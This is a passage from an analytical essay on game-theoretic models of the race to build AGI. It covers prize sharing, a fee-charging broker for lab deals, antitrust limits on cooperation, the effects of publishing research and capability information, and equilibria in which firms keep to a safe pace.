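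Owning shares in a rival has an advantage over a promise to split the prize, because the shares change hands before anyone knows who will win. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that the companies developing AGI have shareholders all over the world, with measures to reduce the risk of expropriation. Some developers already own part of a rival. According to Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, Microsoft, Google and Amazon invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which spend money on the investors' cloud services in return. Google also builds frontier models, so it would gain something even if it lost to a company it had invested in. But shareholders still depend on a court or government that can make the winner respect their rights.

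### Does a secured share weaken effort?

We can't answer this with either model, because V grows by itself in Tan's model, and the teams' capabilities are given in the other. We can get a rough idea by having two developers compete as in the three-lab example, with effort in place of speed. If effort has a constant unit cost, each developer's effort is proportional to the gap between the payoffs from winning and losing, which is (1 − 2S)pV. Raising S from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts both that gap and each developer's effort by three quarters.

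Safety research is different because it also protects a developer from the damage. An extra percentage point of p is worth ((1 − S)V + D)/100 to the leader. At V = 5 and D = 10, raising S from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers this by about a tenth, from 0.145 to 0.130, while its value to the follower rises from 0.105 to 0.120. So a secured share would mostly weaken the effort to be first, which is the aim if haste is the main problem. The public would also wait longer for any benefits of the technology.

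Prize sharing works less well when each developer believes it is safer than its rival. Tan calls the extra reason to go first the "saviour premium", and cites statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of the attitude. Suppose each developer thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 percent. At S = 0.4, each now pre-empts once V reaches 2.78 instead of 6.25, so this share no longer closes the range. With a perceived difference of ten percentage points, each would rather lead than follow at any value of V. Here the size of the danger does affect the decision, but it makes developers go sooner, because they are more afraid of letting the rival go first. An agreement to split the prize would therefore need some way for developers to check each other's safety work.

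### Why pooling brings deployment nearer

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) starts from Tan's two thresholds but lets any number of labs make deals in pairs. Two labs might use each other's compute, exchange datasets or share design discoveries that don't affect their direct competition. If their values are V₁ and V₂, a deal adds (k − 1)(V₁ + V₂), where k is more than 1, and the labs split this gain equally.

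For two equal labs, k = 1.1 means that both values rise by 10 percent. Suppose that values grow by 40 percent a year and that, without the deal, the labs would deploy after four years of safety research, with an 80 percent chance of a safe outcome. The deal immediately raises both values by about three months' growth. The value at which the labs pre-empt each other hasn't changed, so they reach it about three months earlier. They therefore do about three months less safety research, which lowers the chance of a safe outcome from 80 to about 78 percent and raises each lab's expected damage from 2 to about 2.2.

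A deal can therefore benefit both partners and still make the race more dangerous, even if neither reduces its precautions. The part of that danger that falls on other labs and the public is a hazard externality.

### A broker that taxes the deals

Kapelko assumes that labs rarely make such deals on their own because the deals take too much work to arrange. Labs would have to find compute, data and designs that fit together, agree on who owns the results, draw up a contract without revealing secrets, and check that the other side complies. Kapelko proposes a broker that would do all this for a fee, without any government having to force labs to take part. The broker would spend the fees on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

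The fee is a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their actions do to others. It equals the fall in the chance of a safe outcome, multiplied by D and 2. In the example, the chance of safety rises by about 8 percentage points a year near deployment and the deal takes away a quarter of a year, so the fee is roughly 0.08 × 0.25 × 10 × 2, or 0.4.

Kapelko gets the factor of 2 by adding the two labs' gains together, although each lab's own date moves only once. The result is still right for two labs, because both suffer the damage. But with five labs, the fee would cover only 40 percent of the damage to the industry, and it never covers damage to the public.

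The fee must also be lower than what the deal is worth to the labs. Kapelko's working hypothesis is that large labs would gain far more than any reasonable fee, but in the example they don't. Even just before deployment, when each lab's AGI is worth 1.56, the deal adds only 0.31 in total, less than the fee of 0.4. No lab would take the deal, which is how a tax on harm should work when the harm exceeds the gain, but the fund would then have no money for safety research. If values grew by 100 percent a year instead, a deal would bring deployment forward by only about five weeks and the fee would fall to 0.16. Deals would then be worthwhile, but only in about the last eight months before deployment, when there would be little chance to build up a fund.

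### What the fund would have to achieve

The aim is to close Tan's range by raising p, the chance of safety, instead of S. At S = 0.1, p would have to rise from 80 to 98.75 percent, which takes about 2.7 times as much accumulated safety learning. If the winner took everything, the range would never close completely. Splitting the prize therefore complements research funding by lowering the p that research must reach, which at S = 0.3 would be 92.5 percent. If safety research starts from a low level, doubling the number of deals shortens the time needed by only about 30 percent, because money that arrives late has little time to contribute.

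Kapelko argues that even the first deal would help because it funds safety research. But the deal also leaves less time for that research. In the example it removes 3 of 48 months, so the money would have to make safety learning about 7 percent faster to make up for the lost time. Setting the fee equal to the damage doesn't guarantee this, because the fee determines how much the broker collects, not what the research achieves.

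The proof that the range eventually closes assumes that deals never fall below some steady rate. Kapelko then compares how fast the fund grows with how fast the leading lab approaches deployment, but uses the lab's ordinary growth rate and leaves out the jumps in value that the deals cause. This is a serious omission, since those jumps are the reason for charging the fee. If we include them, more deals speed up both the fund and the lab, so having more deals no longer ensures that the fund wins.

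The research must also not speed up capabilities, as some safety work does, for example when a method for understanding a model also shows how to improve it. Kapelko proposes that the broker measure how strongly each project's results correlate with models' general capabilities, and fund only projects with a low correlation. Above a critical level of this leakage, no number of deals would let the fund win. The critical level is lower if deployment is near or a lot of safety work remains. With a stricter way of counting accumulated safety, any leakage makes a very large number of deals counterproductive. Kapelko concedes that researchers have no agreed way to tell which work on understanding models is free of leakage, and that some is probably unavoidable.

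Once the broker has introduced two labs, they could also make their next deal directly and avoid the fee. Kapelko answers that the broker would exclude them from all later deals. If a lab saves 1 by going around the broker once, but would otherwise gain 3 from a deal every year, it loses far more than it saves, provided it expects many more years of deals. But races end, and exclusion from future deals matters little to a lab that expects to deploy AGI next year.

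The proposal is a single-author preprint with no data. It allows for N labs but keeps the thresholds of a two-player race, so it can't show how a third lab would react to a deal between two rivals. The deal might help those two catch up with a cautious leader, for instance, and in the 2013 model with public information, a smaller lead means less safety. The proposal would also have little influence on government projects. Kapelko expects export controls and political rivalry to rule out deals between the United States and China, with or without a broker. I find the warning about untaxed deals much more convincing than the remedy, because the warning assumes only that pooling helps labs advance and leaves less time for safety research.

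### Deals that rivals already make

In May 2026, Anthropic rented a data centre from SpaceX, whose AI division develops rival models. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that the deal covers all the capacity of the Colossus 1 site, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Three months earlier, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had called Anthropic "evil". Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage were growing at a rate of 80 times a year, and it was so short of compute that it had limited customers' usage.

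Anthropic rented this computing power rather than pooling its own with SpaceX's. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* describes Anthropic's access as exclusive, and SpaceX had already moved its own training to another site, Colossus 2. Still, the deal is evidence against Kapelko's assumption that labs need a broker, at least for plain computing power, which is much easier to price and hand over than data or designs. The deal also included no fee for safety research. It is hard to tell how much it sped up the race, because serving more customers is different from training stronger models, but the deal would presumably free some of Anthropic's other chips for research.

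The contract also gives one competitor some power over another. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes Musk as reserving the right to take back the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison notes that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, and sees this as a new supply risk for Anthropic. Such a clause could in principle enforce safety commitments, but a supplier that competes with its customer has an obvious reason to misuse it.

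Labs have been more protective of their models. According to *Could Internal Model Transparency Tame the AI Race*, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access to its models in August 2025 because OpenAI staff were using Anthropic's coding tool shortly before the launch of GPT-5. The essay proposes requiring any lab that uses a new model internally to offer it to researchers at rival labs, so that no lab could gain a private advantage. Publishing discoveries would go further, and in Gan's model it slows labs to the pace they would choose jointly.

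The two companies did cooperate on safety in the same year, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, welcomes this as a start but sees the restriction to public models as a possible weakness, since deeper cooperation could catch problems earlier.

### What competition law allows

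In the United States, the main legal limit on such arrangements is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without asking about their purpose. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

Felstead thinks most cooperation on safety would probably survive this second test. Labs could, for example, test each other's models, share incident reports or build models together for safety evaluation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives them further protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research contracts, and partners that notify the authorities can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The law doesn't protect partners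 that divide markets, restrict the distribution of their products, or exchange price and sales information that the research doesn't require.

An agreement to slow down is much riskier under antitrust law. If labs signed a contract to pause development whenever a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, Felstead warns, a court could treat it as a plain restriction of output. A lab that paused independently would be fairly safe, because there would be no agreement to condemn, and so would labs that paused because the law required it. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. OpenAI could stop competing unilaterally, but it would need the other lab's consent to assist, so Felstead thinks acting on the promise could raise antitrust problems.

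Judged by the race models, these rules are nearly backwards. They are most lenient towards joint research, which can bring deployment nearer, and strictest towards agreements on pace, which would delay it. A European Union regulation that Felstead quotes lists faster launches of new products among the benefits of joint research. This makes sense for ordinary products, where an earlier launch doesn't endanger everyone. Prize sharing could face a similar difficulty, because an agreement to pay the losers works by making rivals less eager to win, and a court might well see that as a restraint of trade. A promise to donate to outsiders looks safer, although the all-or-nothing rule would make separate promises more like an agreement.

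Uncertainty about antitrust law may deter labs from collaborating as much as the law itself. Until December 2024, American labs could consult guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. Under these guidelines, joint research was presumed lawful if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes, though Felstead doubts that frontier labs would have met such conditions. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the guidelines, saying they were no longer reliable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has since acknowledged that the withdrawal left companies without guidance in an important area. On 23 February 2026, the FTC and the Department of Justice opened an inquiry into a replacement, and Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) lists information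 and data sharing among the subjects.

Even if the agencies issued new guidelines, competitors and customers could still bring their own lawsuits, so Felstead prefers legislation. One option is an antitrust exemption for sharing information about serious risks from frontier models, like the one Congress created for cybersecurity threats in 2015. Another is to amend the 1993 law to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

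## What happens when developers publish what they discover?

Unlike pooling research, publishing it requires no contract that competition authorities may want to examine, and rivals can use the results without giving anything back. The effect on a race depends on what a developer publishes. A capability finding, such as a better way to train a model, lets rivals go faster. A safety finding, such as a test that catches a dangerous flaw, can make everyone's systems less dangerous. A fact about how advanced a developer's systems are, such as a score on a hard test, changes only what rivals believe about their chances of winning. One paper often contains all three, but their effects are easier to follow separately.

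### If every lab published at once

Gan considers what would happen if every lab published all its capability findings immediately. The labs would then work from one shared frontier, which would advance at a pace set by the average share of compute they spend on capability research.

Suppose three labs are racing, with Gan's usual numbers, and one does enough extra research to arrive a month sooner if it keeps the results to itself.

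1. If it keeps them, it gains about 0.25 percent of its expected payoff by arriving sooner and another 2.5 percent through better odds of winning the prize.
2. If it publishes, every lab's arrival date moves by the same amount. Its odds stay at one third, so the 2.5 percent disappears.
3. The research is now a third of a shared effort, so it brings the common date forward by only a third of a month. The gain from arriving sooner falls to about 0.08 percent.
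4. The extra research adds the same hazard either way, which is a third of V, the hazard that a month's delay by the whole industry would remove.

So the lab wants to slow down if V/3 is more than 0.25/3, which means V is more than 0.25 percent a month. Labs under a common rule apply the same test, whereas racing labs accept a delay only if V is at least 8.3 percent.

Gan describes this as each lab bearing all the hazard its research adds. But the steps show that each lab still counts only a third of that hazard. Its gain from speed also shrinks to a third, which cancels the advantage it had from undercounting the hazard.

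Under the earlier lottery, which removed only the contest, the labs used 0.33 percent of their compute for capability research, and the takeoff period was 55 months. Full publication lowers the research share to 0.06 percent and lengthens takeoff to 69 months, the same as under the common rule. Only the average share across the labs matters, so one lab could devote 0.18 percent while the other two did no capability research. If publication also kept the labs from repeating each other's work, they would need even less research to keep the same pace.

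Such tiny shares are hard to believe, partly because the model's payoffs exclude what labs earn from customers along the way. A lab that needs a better product next year has a reason to do research even if its rivals can copy the results. I take the proposition as showing the direction of full publication's effect, and the 69 months as an extreme case.

### Three ways real releases fall short

Gan lists three differences between this ideal and what labs would probably do.

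- **Delay.** A lab that publishes six months late has a head start of up to six months. With Gan's contest formula, a lead of that size over two level rivals raises its chance of winning from 33 to 44 percent, so part of the contest returns.
- **Private research.** A lab can use everything its rivals publish and keep its own best work to itself. At the slow pace that full publication produces, bringing its own arrival forward by a month in secret would gain it about 2.75 percent of its payoff, while the added hazard would cost it only about 0.08 percent.
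- **Foreign rivals.** Published findings also reach labs in other countries, which may publish nothing. Gan's model leaves them out.

Private research seems to me the most serious of these, because a lab is most tempted to withhold its findings when every other lab publishes. The proposition describes what labs do once they all publish, but it gives no reason for a lab to start or keep publishing. A rule could require publication, but to enforce it, someone would have to find out what each lab was withholding.

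### Why openness could tighten the race

In 2017, Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the frontier when the most advanced systems arrive.

A developer with a narrow lead can't pause for safety work without losing that lead to a less careful competitor. Bostrom gives the example of a safety method that takes six months to design and test, and that developers can only add once the rest of the system works. The leader would also fall behind if making the system safe greatly reduced its performance, for instance by making it run a hundred times slower. With many competitors near the frontier, at least one would probably be willing to go ahead without safeguards, and it would be harder for all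 of them to agree not to.

The 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues gives the same result when capabilities are public. In the earlier three-team example, the leader had a margin of 0.2 over the second team and chose a safety level of 0.4. If publication halved the margin but didn't change enmity, the leader would choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise from 60 to 80 percent. If publication removed the margin, safety would fall to zero. Gan's labs are also exactly level, but they go very slowly.

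The disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether a developer can still win by taking a risk. In the 2013 model it can, because publication equalises what the teams know but each still chooses its own precautions. In Gan's model, every lab spends 5 percent of its compute on safety, and no lab can gain a lead by speeding up because its rivals get the results too. Real labs with identical algorithms could still skip tests to release first, or buy more chips. Even very thorough publication would leave these ways to compete, so Bostrom's worry seems to me more realistic under any policy labs are likely to adopt.

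Bostrom also distinguishes one developer's decision to publish from a rule that makes everyone do so. A single developer that publishes more will plausibly speed up progress, at least in basic research. A general rule could also speed up progress, but it could instead slow it down, because firms earn less from ideas they can't keep secret. Gan's labs slow down for a similar reason. But Bostrom notes that firms would still benefit from doing open research, because copying takes rivals time, firms need their own researchers to make use of other people's discoveries, and talented researchers prefer employers that let them publish.

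Timing may matter more than any of this. Bostrom argues that if the most dangerous systems are still far off, whatever a lab publishes today will have spread by the time they arrive, so early openness does little to make the final stage of the race closer. A lab could therefore publish early and stop later. But a lab that can stop publishing whenever it likes has not promised to share the benefits of AI, and such a promise is part of the appeal of openness because it would give rivals less reason to hurry.

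### What economists found about research that leaks

Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary industries, where one firm's research also helps its competitors. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that do research to cut their production costs. A fraction β of each firm's cost reduction spills over to the other.

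When one firm's research lowers its own costs, it takes customers from its rival, but spillovers from that research also lower the rival's costs. In the model, these two effects balance when half of the research spills over (β = 1/2). Below that level, research harms the rival, so firms that set their research budgets jointly do less of it than firms that decide separately. Above it, research helps the rival, and joint decisions lead to more research. If everything spills over, firms that decide separately each do half as much research as they would with no spillovers, and deciding jointly would more than double that reduced amount.

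*Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) compares what happens when firms do or don't share all their research results, and when they set their research budgets jointly or separately. If firms share everything but set budgets separately, each relies on the others' research, which slows technical progress and raises prices. Sharing everything and setting budgets jointly gives the best results for firms and customers combined, at least when firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

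Neither model includes a catastrophe, and including one would change which results count as good. Full sharing with separate budgets slows progress, which in Gan's model makes it attractive for capability research. The labs and the public want more safety research, so for that work it would be better to share the results and also agree on how much each lab contributes.

### Safety findings as a public good

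A public good benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose one of three labs can run a safety project at a cost of 3. Each lab that uses the result removes a danger, and removing it is worth ⅔ to each of the three labs.

The project is worth ⅔ to the lab if it keeps the result to itself, and 2 to each of the three labs if it publishes and they all use the result. The lab therefore gains from publishing a safety finding it already has, even though its rivals benefit just as much. But it wouldn't pay 3 for a project that is worth only 2 to it, even though the project is worth 6 to the three labs together. If the project cost 1.5, a lab that could publish would gain by doing it alone, but each lab would rather wait for another to do it.

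Emery-Xu and colleagues point to a similar pattern in pollution. Since 1985, states have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides. The researchers attribute this to states keeping more of the benefit when they cut sulphur. They also find that when the loser's precautions count towards overall safety, fairly capable states can become the most dangerous. This matters because such states often win.

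Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Outsiders may be especially useful here, because developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, which they can measure more objectively. Outsiders may also care more about the public benefit than a company does. A lab unusually devoted to safety would be an exception, since opening its work could bring in less careful people.

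Better safety knowledge can also make labs go faster. In Gan's calibration, if labs learned 25 percent more from safety research each month, the chance of catastrophe at the original pace would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing labs would respond by raising the share of compute they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance would rise to 66 percent. The faster pace would cancel about a quarter of the improvement, so publishing safety findings would still be well worth it.

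### Waiting for a rival to go first

Labs also learn about safety from rivals' deployments. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can deploy a system now, or test it first and deploy later. A safe system always passes the test, and an unsafe one is caught with probability β. The firm keeps the test result to itself, but deployment shows everyone whether the system is safe. If it isn't, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws the system. A firm that deploys a safe system first keeps a share k > 1/2 of the later market.

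Suppose the two systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, and the chance that they are unsafe is 60 percent. The whole market is worth 1 in each of two periods, and a disaster costs the firms that deployed a total of 1. Each firm's expected payoff is then:

| | Both wait | Deploys first, rival waits | Waits, rival deploys first | Both deploy first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
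| Small head start, weaker tests (k = 0.6, β = 0.8) | 0.092 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.100 |
| Large head start, better tests (k = 0.9, β = 0.9) | 0.143 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.100 |

In the top row, each firm does better to wait, whatever the other does, because it could learn from a rival's deployment whether its own system is safe without deploying it. Both wait, although each would earn slightly more if both deployed. In the bottom row, each does better to deploy first, whatever the other does, and both end up with 0.100 instead of 0.143. Choi and colleagues call the first outcome insufficient entry and the second a race to the bottom.

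Insufficient entry reduces the firms' profits, but it may benefit the public, since people outside the firms suffer most of the harm in a large disaster. Choi and colleagues find that if this harm is large enough, society is generally best off when neither firm deploys in the first period, unless later benefits count for much more than present ones.

The firms in the model never publish test results, but we can work out what would happen if they did. When both firms wait, an unsafe system is released unless both tests catch the flaw. If the firms shared results, one successful test would stop both releases. In the top row, the chance of a disaster after waiting would fall from about 22 to 2 percent, and each firm's payoff from waiting would double to 0.188. Waiting would then be the best joint outcome as well as what each firm prefers. In the bottom row, the payoff from waiting would rise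 from 0.143 to 0.197, above the 0.160 from deploying first. Both waiting would become an equilibrium, though both rushing would remain one, as in a stag hunt.

Before running the tests, the firms would probably have to agree to publish the results. In this model, a firm that has found a flaw gains nothing by warning its rival, because the harm falls only on firms that deploy. If the flaw could cause a catastrophe that hit everyone, the firm would have a strong reason to warn its rival.

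Publishing capability findings could also do harm by making developers' systems more similar. Bostrom notes that developers who use the same code may build systems with the same flaws. In the model of Choi and colleagues, similarity also makes a race to the bottom more likely, because a firm with a safe system can expect a similar rival system to be safe too. This makes a head start in the later market more valuable. For example, with perfect tests, k = 0.9 and a 55 percent chance that each system is unsafe, both firms waiting is an equilibrium if the two risks are uncorrelated. If their correlation is above about 0.2, each firm does better by rushing, whatever the other does.

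### Facts about who is ahead

Emery-Xu and colleagues study how states act when they learn how capable their rivals are. In their two-state version of the 2013 model, luck also affects who wins, and a lead matters more when m is higher.

For two states that know they are level, we can find the equilibrium by balancing two effects of a small cut in safety, ε. If both have a safety level of s, the cut raises a state's chance of winning by εm/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es, where e is enmity, so the expected gain is es × εm/4. The cut also makes the state's technology more dangerous if it was going to win anyway. The chance of that is one half, so this lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The two effects balance at s = 2/(em). If that is more than 1, both states choose full safety.

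The same reasoning works for states that aren't level, although each then has its own safety level. With an enmity of 0.9, the chance of disaster in percent is:

| What the states know | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They are level | 0 | 56 | 78 |
| One leads by 0.2 | 2 | 53 | 73 |
| One leads by 0.5 | 5 | 41 | 53 |
| One leads by 1 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Nothing, not even their own capability (M = 1.44) | 0 | 1 | 11 |

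At m = 5 or 10, learning that the race is close is dangerous, and learning that one state is far ahead is much less dangerous. At m = 2, learning that one state is far ahead is the more dangerous of the two. States that are level take no risks because cutting safety would gain them little, while a state that is behind cuts some safety because it would probably lose otherwise.

Complete ignorance is rare, however. States usually know their own capability but not their rival's, and disclosure lets them learn about each other. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, this raises the overall danger only when m is above the earlier threshold of about 6. As m falls, states that know they are closely matched quickly become more careful, while states that can't see their rival's capability change much less. Weak states in that second group keep taking risks in the hope that their rival is weak too.

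Even above 6, the case for secrecy in this example isn't strong. Under the 2013 formulas, the chance of disaster approaches 49 percent as m grows without limit, whether capabilities are private or public. With these values, secrecy helps only over a middle range of m. It helps more when capabilities vary more widely between states.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in a technology's development and higher once researchers know what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and spending rose steeply. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have made the project more urgent anyway.

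For AI, this pattern suggests that developers should be open about capability while nobody knows which methods will work, and more careful once progress comes mainly from doing more of what already works. Mistaken beliefs can also raise the risk. If two evenly matched states believed m was 10 when it was actually 5, they would accept a 78 percent chance of disaster instead of 56 percent. A developer that exaggerates how certain its next advance is could therefore make its rivals more reckless, even if it reveals no technical secrets.

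Two nuclear cases show how disclosure and secrecy might each prevent a race. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty know that they are far behind the nuclear powers, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this makes a race look futile to them. South Africa kept its programme hidden and had built six weapons by 1990 without prompting rivals to follow. Neither case isolates the effect of information, because the treaty also offers its members peaceful nuclear technology and racing could bring strong international retaliation.

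In the model, developers don't choose what to reveal. A real developer with a long lead may want to show it off to discourage rivals, while one with a narrow lead may prefer to say nothing. Rivals who understand this could take silence as a sign that the race is close, so a policy of voluntary disclosure might reveal more than the quiet developers intended.

Bostrom suggests that some developers may also choose whom to tell about their capabilities, and notes that governments could use such information to see when and where to step in. A developer that told only a regulator or an outside evaluator would give society some warning without showing a rival how close it is. But if developers have agreed to slow down together, each needs to know about the others' capabilities, and Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain.

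## Can developers keep to a safe pace without being forced?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing frontier AI. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in the market. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh describe these calls and ask when firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

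### Keeping level with safety research

In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so a firm that pauses keeps the capability it has. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate never falls as the distance above the threshold grows, and usually rises. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g.

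Racing makes a firm's own profits grow at rate α and its rival's shrink at a smaller rate β. Suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent, the threshold rises at half the racing speed, and firms discount the future at 15 percent a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Most of the game's outcome then depends on two comparisons.

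1. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year, and if both pace, by 5 percent. Racing together is therefore better for them if the hazard is below 5 percent a year. Permanent pacing can't last in that case, because a firm that races gets at least the payoff from joint racing, whatever its rival does.
2. Suppose the leading firm is on the threshold and expects its rival to race no matter what. Pacing costs the leader 10 points of growth, half of α, because the rival's speed is the same either way. Racing is therefore the leader's best response if the hazard is below 10 percent a year.

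In general, the two boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Below the lower boundary, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between the two boundaries, both are equilibria. Above the upper boundary, only pacing is. At a hazard of 7 percent a year, for example, a firm's future is worth 10 times its current annual profit if both firms pace and 8.3 times if both race, but neither firm can get the better outcome by slowing down alone.

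If the hazard rises with distance, the same boundaries apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing forever from the threshold worth as little as it is under the rising one. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of a rising hazard in the middle range, a leader considers pacing until its rival catches up. Against a rival that never slows, pacing would bring the leader 0.3396 per unit of its current profit and racing straight away would bring 0.3448, a small difference but enough to keep the race going.

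In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader may wait for it. Whether two level firms pause also depends on how far above the threshold they already are, because their existing systems stay dangerous during a pause. In the example, at a hazard of 7 percent, they wait if safety research can catch up within about 20 months, and otherwise both keep racing. At 20 percent, they wait if it can catch up within about five years. So firms too far above the threshold may keep racing even when the danger is high enough to rule out endless racing from the threshold itself.

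### Faster safety research and more patient firms

Faster progress on safety favours pacing, because firms that keep level with the threshold give up less speed. If the threshold in the example rose at 80 percent of racing speed instead of half, the boundaries would fall to 2 and 4 percent a year, and a hazard of 7 percent would rule out the racing equilibrium. Faster safety progress helps less if the danger rises in proportion to how far firms are past the threshold, because racing firms pull away from a fast-moving threshold slowly and so run little risk for a long time. Racing can then remain an equilibrium however close g is to 1.

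In Gan's model, more productive safety research makes labs race faster because it leaves less danger for a month's delay to remove. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it makes the safe pace itself faster. Safety research could easily do both, so Gan's result need not contradict theirs, though it looks like the opposite.

A lower discount rate also favours pacing if the hazard rises with distance, since patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous part of the race. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate doesn't move the boundaries.

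Patient firms can also cooperate in a less safe way. The results above cover only strategies that depend on the firms' current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also study subgame-perfect equilibria, in which a firm may respond to anything that has happened so far, but only with threats and promises it would actually carry out. If the discount rate and the hazard add up to less than α, firms in the middle range can take turns developing above the threshold, and both earn more than they would by pacing. In the example, a discount rate of 12 percent and a hazard of 7 percent would be enough.

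If the hazard is below the lower boundary and firms start level on the threshold, endless racing is the only subgame-perfect outcome when the firms are impatient enough. In the example, the discount rate and the hazard must add up to more than 50 percent a year for this to hold. Permanent pacing is still impossible for more patient firms, but the result does not rule out other arrangements, such as taking turns.

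Above the lower boundary, the threat of a race can keep firms to the safe pace. Each firm keeps to that pace as long as both always have, and if either one races, both race from then on. The threat is credible in the middle range because a firm's best response to a rival that races is to race too.

### Why hidden progress weakens restraint

The threat works less well if a firm can break the pattern without its rival noticing. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability is hidden from the rival and brings neither profit nor danger. A firm that starts racing in secret can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out. Both then race at the same top speed, so the rival never closes the gap.

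Their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing survives in the example:

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest lag |
| --- | --- |
| Below 5% | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 5.2% | About 5 months |
| 5.5% | About 1 year |
| 7% | About 4.7 years |
| 10% or more | Pacing survives any lag |

With these numbers, a lag of a few months matters only if the danger is barely high enough to sustain pacing. But profits in AI can grow much faster than 20 percent a year. If the rates of growth, discounting and danger were all ten times higher, every lag in the table would be a tenth as long, and 4.7 years would become less than six months.

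Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. They suggest doing this through an evaluator embedded in the firm, such as METR, which assesses frontier models. As argued earlier, disclosing who is ahead can make a race more dangerous, but firms that have agreed on a pace need that information to hold each other to it.

### Three or more firms

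Fudenberg and Koh solve this game only for two firms, but the threat of a race seems to work with more. Suppose a third firm joins the example and each rival that races cuts a firm's profits by 10 percent a year. If everyone races, profits don't grow, just as they don't when everyone paces. Racing then brings only danger, so the lower boundary falls from 5 percent to zero. If the two rivals together cut a firm's profits by only 10 percent a year, the boundary stays at 5 percent. The extra firm doesn't make pacing harder to sustain in either case, as long as everyone sees a breach immediately.

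With more firms, that condition is harder to meet and the punishment is less targeted. If one firm cheated, all the others would start racing, including those that had kept to the pace and would rather overlook a small breach. The model doesn't cover a firm that refuses to join from the start. In the three-lab example, such a refusal made restraint a losing choice for the other two. The model also doesn't cover how long a leader would wait for several followers, each of which would take part of the leader's profits when it caught up.

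### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Whether restraint can last without enforcement depends largely on which game the developers are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better to race whatever the others do, while in a stag hunt, each would rather hold back if the others do. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American policy research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show that one simple model can produce either game.

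Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development of AGI, and exactly one of them gets there first. The first gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first, and if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, a country's expected payoffs are:

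| | Rival develops normally | Rival accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, c = 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Accelerated, c = 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Normal, c = 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Accelerated, c = 3 | 5 | 3 |

At c = 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. At c = 3, it is a stag hunt, because accelerating against a patient rival loses a point. The game changes where c equals the expected gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 here.

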